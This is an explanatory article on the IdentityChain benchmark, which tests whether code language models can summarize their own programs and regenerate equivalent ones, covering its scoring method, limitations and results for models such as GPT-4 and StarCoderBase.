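# IdentityChain: testing the self-consistency of code language models

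## Why accuracy scores can miss a model's misunderstanding of its own code

IdentityChain tests whether a language model can correctly describe a computer program it wrote and then rebuild the same program from that description. Marcus Min, Yangruibo Ding and colleagues at Columbia University and IBM Research introduced it in *Beyond Accuracy*, which they released in October 2023 and published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024. They argue that the usual scores measure how often a model gets separate tasks right, but not whether its answers to those tasks agree with one another.

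A code language model is a large language model that people use to write, describe or change programs. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. An early example is Codex, a GPT model that Chen, Tworek and colleagues trained on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). A version of Codex powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

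In code generation, a model writes a program from a specification, a description in ordinary language of what the program must do. The specification is usually a docstring, the description that programmers put at the top of a function. In code summarization, the model writes a docstring for a given program.

### How researchers scored the two tasks in 2023

HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems by Chen and colleagues, set the pattern for scoring code generation. They wrote the problems by hand because the public code in Codex's training data already contained solutions to many existing ones. Each problem gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a docstring, and the model writes the function's body. In one problem, for example, the function must return a list with every element increased by one. Unit tests then run the function on particular inputs and compare its output with the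 right answers. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average.

The score is Pass@1, the share of problems for which the model's single program passes all the tests. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ programs passes. Chen and colleagues estimated pass@k by generating $n = 200$ programs for each problem, counting the number $c$ that passed, and averaging

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

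over the problems. For $k = 1$ this reduces to $c/n$. Under greedy decoding, where the model always chooses the most probable next token, there is only one program per problem to count. Codex reached 28.8% on this measure in 2021, and GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved nothing.

Running a program is more reliable than comparing its text with a reference solution, because two programs can differ in every line and still compute the same thing. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs by how much of their wording matched the reference solutions, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

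The other common benchmark was MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which Austin, Odena and colleagues introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). It holds 974 short Python tasks written by crowd workers, with three tests each, and the median solution is five lines long. With so few tests per task, a faulty program can pass. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built a more rigorous version of HumanEval, called HumanEval+, and found that Pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%. Min and colleagues used HumanEval+ and a cleaned-up MBPP. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) still describes running code against tests as the standard way to evaluate code models.

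A docstring cannot be run, so summarization needed another kind of score. Researchers mostly borrowed BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts how many words and short word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) names it as the most commonly used metric for the task, and Min and colleagues report that most code models still relied on it in 2023. But summaries that describe different programs can share most of their words. "Returns the largest even number in the list" and "returns the largest odd number in the list" differ by only one word. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) found that other metrics came closer than BLEU to human ratings of how similar two summaries were.

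BLEU also needs a reference text, which doesn't exist for a program that a model has just generated. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Codex to write docstrings, which they wanted for safety reasons, to describe the intent behind generated code. They had no good automatic way to score the docstrings, so they graded 1,640 of them by hand. A docstring counted as correct if it "uniquely and accurately specifies the code body". By that standard the model was right 20.3% of the time on a single attempt, while its code-writing counterpart passed 32.2% of the time. The docstrings often left out an important detail, such as an instruction to give the answer to two decimal places, or described an unrelated problem that the model had made up from the function's name. More recent work tries to avoid the need for a reference text. For example, *ReFEree* (2026) scores whether a summary is factually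 consistent without one.

### The case for a round trip

Min and colleagues treat code generation as translation from English into Python, and code summarization as translation from Python back into English. Both translations should preserve meaning. Meaning here is the program's input-output behavior, leaving aside its complexity, security and readability. If both translations preserve it, a program that is summarized and then regenerated from the summary should behave the same, however different its text looks. A trustworthy model should therefore be able to describe the programs it has written and write correct programs from its own descriptions. Min and colleagues call this property self-consistency.

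Separate benchmarks for code generation and summarization never require a model to work from its own output. In HumanEval and MBPP, people wrote every docstring the model receives. In a summarization benchmark that uses BLEU, each program comes with a reference description, so the program cannot be one the model has just written. A model could therefore do well on both kinds of benchmark while writing descriptions that it cannot turn back into the right program.

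Chen and colleagues had already used the step from code back to docstring to choose among programs. When Codex had produced several programs for a problem, they used the docstring-writing model to calculate how probable the original docstring was given each program, and picked the program that made it most probable. This beat picking at random but did worse than picking the program to which Codex had assigned the highest average log-probability per token. Min and colleagues instead use the step from code back to docstring to evaluate the model.

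*Beyond Accuracy* opens with a real case involving OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Given a docstring, the model wrote a correct program. It then summarized that program in a new docstring, which was also correct, so by the usual scoring it had 100% accuracy on both tasks. But when asked to write a program from the new docstring, it produced one that behaved differently from the first.

The description was sound, so this chain broke at the last step, which is an ordinary code generation task. GPT-3.5 could solve the problem in the benchmark's wording but failed to solve it in its own. Pass@1 could not detect this failure because the benchmark contains only the original wording. A chain can also break at the description. If a summary leaves out "to two decimal places", as some of the Codex docstrings did, a program that follows the summary will return an unrounded number, and its output will no longer match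 the original program's.

Min and colleagues point out that a model that is always accurate must also be self-consistent. The two properties can differ in practice because real models make mistakes and real benchmarks contain only a few hundred problems, each worded one way. A model can also be self-consistent and wrong, so testing self-consistency is more than measuring accuracy on more inputs. Suppose a model is asked for a function that returns the largest even number in a list, but writes one that returns the largest odd number. If it then describes that function correctly and writes an equivalent one from the description, it has preserved the meaning of its own program. Min and colleagues use the term "strong self-consistency" only for cases where the first program is also correct.

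### Other meanings of "consistency"

Self-consistency in IdentityChain is easy to confuse with a better-known technique of the same name. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to improve a model's answers. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that it reasons along different paths, and the technique takes the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. That technique compares repeated attempts at one task, whereas IdentityChain checks for agreement between different tasks, normally with a single greedy attempt at each, and does not change the model's answers.

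Older research also tests whether models respond consistently to related inputs. A typical test checks whether a model that accepts "X is a dog" also accepts "X has a tail". Min and colleagues exclude most of this work from their definition of self-consistency because people or algorithms produce the related inputs, whereas their test requires the model to produce the second input itself. In *Separating form and meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) give two reasons for this requirement. If the model wrote both versions of a question, a contradiction between its answers cannot come from misreading somebody else's wording. And because the model writes a new second version for every evaluation, that version cannot leak into the training data of later models.

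Two earlier projects made models work from their own output. In *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023) hid a number in a mathematics question, gave the model one of its own candidate answers, and checked whether it could recover the number. It did so more often when the candidate answer was right. Ohmer and colleagues had ChatGPT translate questions between English, German and Chinese and answer both versions. When asked to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, it gave matching answers in 70% to 86% of cases, depending on the languages.

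Min and colleagues argue that neither method works for open-ended output. A hidden number has one correct value, and a program can check it by comparing two strings. Ohmer and colleagues' questions allow only "yes" or "no", or a choice among A, B and C. A programming problem has any number of correct solutions, of any length, and so does the task of describing one. Wang and colleagues note the same limit on their voting method, which needs a fixed set of possible answers unless there is a good measure of agreement between longer texts. IdentityChain avoids this problem by running two programs and comparing what they do.

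### A premise about specifications, and a strong conclusion

The argument assumes that specifications are valid and unambiguous, and Min and colleagues consider only such specifications in their definitions. If a specification is ambiguous, two programs can differ without either being wrong. For example, MBPP originally contained the instruction "Write a python function to count the number of squares in a rectangle." For a rectangle of two by three units, the answer is six if only unit squares count, and eight if the two larger squares count as well. A model might write a program that returns eight, summarize it in the same vague words, and then write a program from that summary that returns six. The model would fail the test even though each program fits the description it came from.

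Austin and colleagues found that some questions in the MBPP benchmark were ambiguous, lacked detail or came with unexpected tests, and they produced a hand-checked set of 426. On the 100 problems in both the original and edited sets, their model's success rate rose from 63% to 79% with the edited versions. Some of that gain came from tidier function signatures and tests, so it does not isolate the effect of ambiguity, but it suggests that faults in the questions caused a fair share of the model's apparent errors.

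Editing in advance can fix only the first docstring in a chain, because the model writes the later ones during the test. A vague summary can reasonably count as an error, as it did for Chen and colleagues, who required a docstring to specify its program uniquely. But such an error shows that the model described the code badly, and the model may still have understood the code well.

Min and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that a failure of self-consistency reveals "a lack of understanding of the shared semantics" of natural language and code and therefore undermines the model's trustworthiness. They say outright that GPT-3.5 does not understand what the programs and specifications in the opening example mean. Austin and colleagues made a similar remark in 2021 because even their best models generally could not predict what a program would output for a given input. Ohmer and colleagues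 also use inconsistency as a test of understanding, but their follow-up, *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024), adds that the inference holds provided the model understands that the two versions are equivalent. The GPT-3.5 example does not check whether the model would have recognized its own docstring and the original as descriptions of the same function.

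## How IdentityChain runs and scores a chain

A chain starts from a docstring in the benchmark, which Min and colleagues label $nl_0$ (for natural language). The model writes a program $pl_0$ (for programming language) from it, then a new docstring $nl_1$ from that program, then a program $pl_1$ from the new docstring, and so on:

$$nl_0 \to pl_0 \to nl_1 \to pl_1 \to nl_2 \to pl_2 \to \cdots$$

Each prompt contains only the text from the previous step and one worked example of the expected format, so the model cannot look back at the original docstring. On HumanEval+, the worked example is the benchmark's first problem, which leaves 163 for the test. From MBPP, Min and colleagues took 257 hand-checked problems and rewrote their instructions as docstrings. The chain length $n$ is the number of times the model goes from program to description and back. They set it to five, so a full chain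 takes eleven generations.

The problems come with descriptive function names, such as `has_close_elements`. Once the model has written the first program, IdentityChain replaces the name with `func`, because otherwise the model could work from the name and ignore the code. Min and colleagues show one case where GPT-3.5 did this, after writing an incorrect program that didn't do what the function's name suggested. GPT-3.5 described what the name suggested when it summarized the program under its original name, but described the code correctly when the function was renamed `func`.

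In that case the original name would have made a self-consistent model look inconsistent. A descriptive name could also hide a real failure, since a model could use the name to fill a gap in its own docstring. The first step keeps the original name, so Pass@1 still measures the usual code generation task.

### The definition and the two scores

Min and colleagues write $sem(x)$ for the meaning of a program or specification $x$. They don't commit to a theory of what meanings are, but they assume that every valid program and every unambiguous specification has exactly one. A model is self-consistent with respect to $nl_0$ if

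$$sem(pl_i) = sem(nl_{i+1}) = sem(pl_{i+1}) \quad \text{for every } i \geq 0.$$

In other words, everything the model writes from the first program onward has the same meaning. In mathematics, an identity is an operation that leaves its input unchanged. IdentityChain takes its name from this term because each translation should leave the meaning unchanged.

The original docstring $nl_0$ does not appear in this condition, so the first program may be wrong. Strong self-consistency adds the requirement that it is right:

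$$sem(nl_0) = sem(pl_0).$$

Nobody can run an infinite chain or try every possible specification, so the scores use a fixed chain length $n$ and a benchmark of $m$ problems. For problem number $j$, $sc_{n,j}$ is 1 if the meaning stays the same through all $n$ steps, and 0 otherwise. The value $ssc_{n,j}$ is 1 if, in addition, the first program is correct. The scores are the averages

$$SC_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} sc_{n,j}, \qquad SSC_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} ssc_{n,j}.$$

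A chain that fails at the second step still counts as a failure at the fifth, even if a later program returns to the original behavior. $SC_n$ and $SSC_n$ therefore cannot rise as $n$ grows. Some decline over a longer chain is unsurprising, but its size is informative.

A model can be consistently wrong because only the first step uses the original docstring. Even if the first program is correct, later ones may not be. The model must describe the program completely and then follow its own description, and a detail lost at either point changes the next program.

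### An example with four problems

The following example is made up to show how the scores relate. A 1 means that the model succeeds on that measure.

| Problem | First program | Later programs | Pass@1 | SC | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the smallest number in a list | Correct | Behave the same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Return the largest even number in a list | Returns the largest odd number | Behave the same | 0 | 1 | 0 |
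| Return the average of a list to two decimal places | Correct | Do not round | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Count the vowels in a word | Misses capital letters | Count capital letters too | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **50%** | **50%** | **25%** |

Pass@1 and SC are both 50%, but the model is correct and self-consistent on different sets of problems. With these two scores, SSC could be anywhere from 0% (no overlap) to 50% (complete overlap), so it must be counted problem by problem.

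In the vowel problem, only the first program is wrong. The model probably described it as "counts the vowels in a word", without mentioning that it missed capitals, and then wrote a correct program from that description. The chain still fails because any change in meaning breaks self-consistency, even one that fixes a mistake.

### Comparing programs by their outputs

The definition involves comparing a program with its description, the description with the next program, and the two programs with each other. Min and colleagues note that having people judge whether a description matches a program is not feasible for a large test. Automatic metrics such as BLEU would not work either, because they need a reference text and the benchmark's docstring can't always serve as one. If the docstring asked for the largest even number but the model wrote a program for the largest odd number, an accurate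 description of that program would differ from the docstring.

IdentityChain therefore compares only successive programs, $pl_i$ and $pl_{i+1}$. Min and colleagues argue that if the model describes a program wrongly, the program it writes from that description is "highly unlikely" to behave like the earlier one. This is plausible, but a faulty description can still go unnoticed. If a docstring reads only "returns the median" and omits what happens when the list has an even number of elements, the model may still average the two middle values because that is the usual convention. The programs can also differ when the docstring is right, because the model can make a programming error afterward, as GPT-3.5 did in the opening example of *Beyond Accuracy*. A mismatch shows that the meaning changed during the round trip, but not at which step.

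Comparing programs is also difficult, because no algorithm can decide for every pair whether they agree on all inputs, and tests can compare them on only some inputs. One simple method, which Min and colleagues call Pass/Fail Match, checks whether both programs pass all the tests or both fail. It works poorly when both fail, because two programs can fail for unrelated reasons. A function that returns the largest odd number and one that always returns zero would both fail the tests for a function meant to return the largest even number, so Pass/Fail Match would treat them as equivalent.

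Test Output Match (TOM) instead compares the exact outputs of the two programs on each test:

$$TOM = \frac{\text{number of tests with matching outputs}}{\text{total number of tests}}.$$

In the made-up averaging problem, suppose there are four tests:

| Input | Output of $pl_0$ | Output of $pl_1$ | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4] | 4.0 | 4.0 | Yes |
| [1, 2] | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| [2, 4, 6] | 4.0 | 4.0 | Yes |
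| [1, 2, 2] | 1.67 | 1.6666666666666667 | No |

TOM is 3/4, and the problem counts as a failure. Self-consistency requires the two programs to have the same meaning, and one differing output proves that they don't. Matching outputs are weaker evidence, because the programs may differ on an input that no test covers. This is a bigger concern for MBPP, which has three tests per problem, than for the version of HumanEval+ that Min and colleagues used, which averages 16.5.

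When the first program passes every test, TOM and Pass/Fail Match usually give the same yes-or-no result, because a second program that also passes must give the right outputs too. TOM's finer detail changes the result mainly when both programs are wrong, so it matters for SC, which includes chains that start from a wrong program, but hardly at all for SSC.

TOM also counts identical error messages as a match. It compares the full message, not only the error type, so two programs that fail with the same type of error but different messages do not match. But a model that writes code with the same syntax error twice gets credit for preserving the program's meaning. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the same rule to compare five programs that GPT-3.5 wrote from one prompt, and also reported results without errors.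 On a set of competition problems at temperature 0, the average share of matching outputs was 0.37 with errors and 0.27 without them, so shared errors can make up a good part of the agreement on hard problems. Min and colleagues do not report scores that leave errors out.

*Beyond Accuracy* defines the one-step score, SC1, in two inconsistent ways. The text describes it as the average TOM between $pl_0$ and $pl_1$, which would give the averaging problem 0.75 points, but the formula for $SC_n$ gives it zero. The published results fit the formula, because every SC1 value corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 163 or 257. For example, GPT-4's 84.0% on HumanEval+ is 137 out of 163.

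Min and colleagues also use SC1 to measure how accurately a model summarizes code. However, SC1 counts any error in the program generated from a summary as a failure of the summary itself. In the opening example, GPT-3.5's correct docstring would count as a failed summary.

### How well TOM agrees with human judgment

To check whether TOM tracks meaning, Min and colleagues used one-step GPT-3.5 chains on the 163 HumanEval+ problems. Human judges decided whether each new docstring $nl_1$ meant the same as the program $pl_0$. Min and colleagues then measured how strongly each automatic metric correlated with these judgments.

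| Metric | What it compares | All 163 problems | 117 problems with a correct first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOM | Outputs of the two programs | .461 | .500 |
| Pass/Fail Match | Whether both programs pass or both fail | .294 | |
| Exact match | Text of the two programs | .285 | |
| CodeBLEU | Wording, syntax and data flow of the two programs | .179 | |
| BERTScore | Docstrings, using a language model's representations of words | | .381 |
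| BLEU | Words and short word sequences in the docstrings | | .285 |
| chrF | Short character sequences in the docstrings | | .271 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared word sequence in the docstrings | | .254 |

The metrics that compare docstrings need a reference, and the original docstring can serve as one only if the first program is correct. GPT-3.5's first program passed all its tests on 117 problems. TOM did best in both comparisons, and it can also score the other 46 problems, where the first program failed at least one test.

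The correlations are moderate. Squaring .461 gives about .21, so TOM accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the human judgments. Part of the disagreement may come from a strict grading rule. The judges marked a docstring wrong if one of its input-output examples was wrong, even if its description was right, but a model can ignore a bad example and still rebuild the right program. The sample is also small enough that the gap between TOM (.500) and BERTScore (.381) could be due to chance.

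The check supports using TOM rather than the other metrics to estimate how often GPT-3.5 describes its programs correctly across many short Python problems. It is too weak to show that a single failed chain means the docstring is wrong. The check also covers only one model, and TOM might do worse for a model whose programs crash more often, because more of the matches would then come from shared error messages.

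The human check by Min and colleagues also doesn't show how well the verdict used in SC and SSC agrees with the judges. That verdict counts three matches out of four as a failure. The check must have used the graded TOM, which scores the same result as 0.75, because TOM's three kinds of correlation with the judges differ (.461, .454 and .410). For two yes-or-no variables all three should be equal, as they are for exact match (.285).

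### Stopping early

IdentityChain stops a chain as soon as a program's text exactly matches the previous program's, or a docstring's text exactly matches the previous docstring's. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt always gives the same answer, so if $pl_2$ is identical to $pl_1$, then $nl_3$ must be identical to $nl_2$, $pl_3$ to $pl_2$, and so on. Continuing the chain, even indefinitely, can't reveal another failure, but any failure before the repeat still counts.

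This reasoning requires the model's output to be deterministic. Min and colleagues ran the open models on their own hardware, where this is nearly true. Even there, greedy output can depend on the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and on how many prompts they process together, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* Such changes alter the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which can slightly change the result and decide between two almost equally probable tokens. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the output for one prompt changed from the 58th token onward when eight copies of the prompt were processed together, but stayed the same with 32 or 128 copies.

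This kind of variation affects exact text matches more than comparisons of what programs do. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats. One model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, wrote identical text in both formats for only 26.2% of HumanEval problems, but the test results agreed for 97.6%. Repeated runs in one format, under controlled settings, were identical. Min and colleagues used a single format for all the open models, so early stopping is a reasonable shortcut for those models.

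It has a weaker basis for OpenAI's models. Their interface did not offer greedy decoding, so Min and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens, to 0. This reduces the randomness but does not remove it. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same prompt five times at temperature 0. For 18.29% of HumanEval problems, no test produced the same output from all five programs. GPT-4-0613, a version that Min and colleagues also tested, varied about as much.

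An exact repeat therefore doesn't guarantee that an OpenAI model will keep repeating itself. The same randomness could also cause some of the measured failures, since a model that can write two different programs from one docstring may fail a round trip even if its summary is perfect. A useful control, which Min and colleagues do not report, would be to have the model write a second program from the unchanged docstring and count how often it differs from the first.

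Google's Gemini is a clearer exception. Its interface sometimes returned no response because of its filters, so Min and colleagues ran it at temperature 0.2. At that setting the model picks tokens with some randomness, so an exact repeat does not guarantee what the next step will produce.

### Chain length and temperature

Most failures appeared within the first three steps. After that, the scores of all the models leveled off or fell only slightly. Many of the surviving chains may have begun to repeat themselves, and a repeating chain cannot fail later. Min and colleagues suggest that researchers with less time or computing power could use chains of fewer than five steps. A later test, *EVALOOOP* (2025), also has models loop between tasks such as code generation and summarization, and scores them by the average number of loops they sustain.

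Min and colleagues also measured SC5 at four temperatures to see whether their results depended on greedy decoding. Every model's score fell as the temperature rose, which makes sense because random choices can change a program even when its description is sound. The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same, so greedy decoding seems adequate for comparing them, but interpreting any one score requires knowing the temperature used. For a fair comparison with Gemini, they refer readers to the other models' results at a temperature of 0.2.

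## What the tested models got right and wrong

No model that Min and colleagues tested preserved the meaning of its programs on every problem, and every model's self-consistency score dropped from the first step of the chain to the fifth. GPT-4 did best, remaining self-consistent after five steps on 76.1% of the 163 HumanEval+ problems and 82.5% of the 257 MBPP problems.

### The models and their prompts

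The abstract of *Beyond Accuracy* mentions eleven models, but the final results cover thirteen. Min and colleagues tested eleven for the first version in October 2023, then added Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo for the February 2024 version.

Six of the thirteen models are foundation models, which continue whatever text they receive. Two are sizes of Code Llama, which Meta made by training its Llama 2 model further on code. The other four are sizes of StarCoderBase, a model trained on a large collection of open-source code. The remaining seven models were also trained to follow instructions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Code Llama-Instruct, and StarChat-Beta, a relative of StarCoderBase.

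Min and colleagues gave each instruction-tuned model general instructions and one worked example, formatted as a chat, and gave each foundation model only the worked example. They adapted the prompt to each model, but the wording may still have affected the results. For the seven-billion-parameter versions of Code Llama and Code Llama-Instruct, they measured Pass@1 scores that differed noticeably from the developers' published scores. They suspect that these models are sensitive to the prompt.

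The scores are now dated. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4-0613, the GPT-4 version tested. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) describes HumanEval and MBPP as saturated, meaning that strong models score too high on them to be distinguished. The results are still useful for examining whether self-consistency measures something that accuracy does not.

### The scores

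The tables give results for eight of the thirteen models. SC1 and SC5 are the percentages of problems where the meaning stayed the same through one and five steps. SSC5 is the percentage where the meaning stayed the same through five steps and the first program was also correct.

**HumanEval+ (163 problems)**

| Model | Pass@1 | SSC5 | SC1 | SC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.8 | 63.8 | 84.0 | 76.1 |
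| GPT-4-Turbo | 81.0 | 59.5 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8 | 40.5 | 56.4 | 50.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.6 | 20.2 | 44.2 | 27.6 |
| StarChat-Beta | 25.2 | 5.5 | 19.6 | 11.0 |
| Code Llama-Instruct 7B | 16.0 | 4.3 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| StarCoderBase 7B | 24.5 | 8.6 | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| StarCoderBase 15B | 27.0 | 8.0 | 20.9 | 17.2 |

**MBPP (257 problems)**

| Model | Pass@1 | SSC5 | SC1 | SC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
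| GPT-4 | 72.8 | 62.6 | 88.7 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 73.9 | 61.5 | 85.6 | 77.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9 | 54.9 | 86.4 | 76.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 57.2 | 30.7 | 61.9 | 44.4 |
| StarChat-Beta | 32.3 | 7.8 | 14.8 | 11.3 |
| Code Llama-Instruct 7B | 22.2 | 11.7 | 30.7 | 25.3 |
| StarCoderBase 7B | 43.6 | 23.0 | 47.1 | 43.6 |
| StarCoderBase 15B | 44.0 | 21.0 | 44.7 | 41.2 |

The largest relative falls that Min and colleagues report are both for StarChat-Beta on HumanEval+. Its score fell by 78.0% from Pass@1 to SSC5, and by 43.8% from SC1 to SC5. StarChat-Beta solved 41 problems with its first program, then failed to preserve the meaning on 32 of them, or 78.0%. As a share of the whole benchmark, the drop from Pass@1 to SSC5 was about 20 percentage points, from 25.2% to 5.5%.

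Gemini Pro had the largest percentage-point drop from Pass@1 to SSC5, about 34 points on HumanEval+. It ran at a temperature of 0.2, though, and the added randomness probably caused some of the drop. GPT-4 had the smallest relative drop on both benchmarks, but it still lost 18 of the 122 HumanEval+ problems it had solved at first.

### Where accuracy and self-consistency diverge

Min and colleagues argue that self-consistency is distinct from accuracy, because some models do better on one and worse on the other. With so few problems, some of these differences could be due to chance, so it helps to convert the percentages into numbers of problems.

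Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a way to judge the gaps. From comparisons of many pairs of models on the same questions, Wang found that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

where $p$ is the score and $N$ the number of questions. By the usual 5% standard, a gap has to be about twice that size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For scores near 50%, this means about 13 problems on HumanEval+ and 16 on MBPP. The bar is somewhat lower for scores closer to 0% or 100%. Wang derived the rule from ordinary benchmark scores, so it is only a rough guide for SC5.

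| Comparison | Benchmark | Problems solved (Pass@1) | Problems self-consistent (SC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | HumanEval+ | 122 and 117 | 124 and 82 |
| | MBPP | 187 and 177 | 212 and 196 |
| GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4 | HumanEval+ | 132 and 122 | 111 and 124 |
| | MBPP | 190 and 187 | 200 and 212 |
| StarChat-Beta and Code Llama-Instruct 7B | HumanEval+ | 41 and 26 | 18 and 23 |
| | MBPP | 83 and 57 | 29 and 65 |
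| Code Llama 13B and Code Llama 7B | HumanEval+ | 58 and 39 | 23 and 31 |
| | MBPP | 119 and 100 | 108 and 112 |

Min and colleagues use GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to argue that accuracy can understate the difference between two models. On HumanEval+, GPT-4 solved only five more problems than GPT-3.5 but was self-consistent on 42 more. Chance could easily explain the accuracy gap but not the self-consistency gap. The self-consistency gap appeared in the first round trip, where GPT-3.5 failed on 71 problems and GPT-4 on 26. Over the next four steps, GPT-3.5 failed on ten more and GPT-4 on thirteen more. The contrast is much weaker on MBPP, where GPT-4 led by 10 problems on accuracy and 16 on self-consistency.

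GPT-4-Turbo appears to have been about as accurate as GPT-4 and somewhat less self-consistent. It scored higher on accuracy and lower on self-consistency on both benchmarks, but each of these gaps is small or borderline on its own. Across both benchmarks combined, GPT-4-Turbo was self-consistent on 311 of 420 problems and GPT-4 on 336, a gap that exceeds Wang's threshold. GPT-4-Turbo's lead in accuracy, 322 problems to 309, does not.

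The clearest reversal is between StarChat-Beta and Code Llama-Instruct 7B on MBPP. StarChat-Beta solved 26 more problems but was self-consistent on 36 fewer, and both gaps are too large to be due to chance. The same reversal appears on HumanEval+, but the difference in self-consistency is only five problems. However, Code Llama-Instruct 7B is among the models whose accuracy did not match the published figure. If another prompt had raised its Pass@1, StarChat-Beta's lead in accuracy might have shrunk or disappeared.

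Min and colleagues also claim that adding parameters does not guarantee better self-consistency. They cite StarCoderBase, whose 7B version had a higher SSC5 than the 15B version on both HumanEval+ (14 problems against 13) and MBPP (59 against 54). This is weak evidence, especially as the two models were also nearly equal in accuracy. Code Llama is a better example, because its 13B version solved 19 more problems than the 7B version on each benchmark but was self-consistent on slightly fewer. The doubt about prompts applies here too, since the 7B version's accuracy also differed from the published figure.

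On both benchmarks, all thirteen models were self-consistent more often on problems that they solved at first than on problems that they got wrong. On HumanEval+, GPT-4 stayed self-consistent on 104 of the 122 problems that it solved at first (85%), but on only 20 of the 41 that it got wrong (49%). For StarCoderBase 7B, the shares were 35% and 10%. A likely reason is that some problems are easier than others, so a model that can write a correct program from the benchmark's docstring can often also describe that program and write it again. Models with higher accuracy therefore have an advantage on SC5, even though SC5 does not require the first program to be correct.

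### What three tests can miss

The scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable because MBPP has far fewer tests per problem, so it is more likely to miss a difference between two programs.

Austin and colleagues found an example in MBPP, a task to remove the first and last occurrences of a given character from a string. Their best model always wrote programs that removed every occurrence, and these passed all three tests because no test string contained the character more than twice. For "hello" and the letter "l", both approaches return "heo". For "hellolloll", the correct answer is "helollol", but a program that removes every "l" returns "heoo".

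In an IdentityChain test, a model could write one of these programs first and the other later. The chain would count as self-consistent because all three outputs would match, even though the meaning had changed.

To estimate how common such gaps are, Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems. Their model had solved 33 of them under the original tests but only 29 under the harder ones, so about 12% of the apparent solutions were wrong. The share of program pairs that only appear to match could be higher or lower than the share of wrong solutions. Two programs by the same model may well contain the same mistake, in which case they do behave alike.

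The tests in HumanEval+ are also better chosen. The full benchmark averages 764 tests per problem, and Min and colleagues used a reduced version. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* says this version keeps the tests needed to exercise the different branches of the code, expose small bugs planted in correct solutions, and catch wrong programs by other language models. The paper also found that using too few tests can put models in the wrong order. Two open models based on Code Llama did no better than ChatGPT on the original HumanEval but outperformed it on HumanEval+. The same could happen with self-consistency scores on MBPP.

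Twelve of the thirteen models had a higher SC1 on MBPP than on HumanEval+. GPT-3.5's score rose from 56.4% to 86.4%, even though its accuracy was slightly lower on MBPP. Differences between programs that the tests missed may explain part of this, but the problems themselves may also contribute. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), which uses the same 257 MBPP problems, notes that they tend to be shorter and more focused than those in HumanEval, which should make the programs easier to describe. Running the same MBPP chains with more tests would help separate the two explanations.

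### Three kinds of mistake

Min and colleagues also read through failed chains and identified three weaknesses in how models understand code. They gave examples of each weakness but did not count how often it occurred.

The first weakness is a poor grasp of data types, the categories, such as whole numbers and text, that determine what a program can do with a value. In the paper's example, a program checks that all three inputs are integers, but the model's summary calls them only "numbers". The original program treats 2.5 differently from 2, while a program written from the summary may treat them alike.

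Models also tend to leave out logic that the code does not state explicitly. Min and colleagues show a program that looks for an even number and returns −1 if it finds none. The code has no explicit "otherwise" branch; it reaches the final instruction when the search fails. The summary describes the search but omits the −1, so a model working from it has to guess what to return and might choose 0 or an empty value. In a second example, the summary omits the −1 that the program returns when no larger number meets its conditions. Min and colleagues call this kind of omission a major root cause of failed chains, but without a count we can't tell what share of the failures it explains.

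The third weakness is predicting what code will do. Models often described a program correctly but added examples with the wrong output. To write a correct example, a model has to work through the program on a particular input without running it. Min and colleagues warn that this weakness would be a problem for programmers who want a model to write tests before the code, because correct code would fail a test with the wrong expected output. Test Output Match can miss this weakness, since a model may ignore the wrong example when it rebuilds the program.

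These examples show errors in the summaries, but they are weaker evidence about what the models understood. Programmers often write "numbers" when they mean integers, and many docstrings don't mention what happens when a search fails. A model that has learned to write ordinary docstrings may leave out such details even if it could state them when asked. Min and colleagues do not report asking the models, for instance, what the program returns for a list with no even numbers. The three weaknesses also don't cover every failure, since the summary in the opening example of *Beyond Accuracy* was correct.

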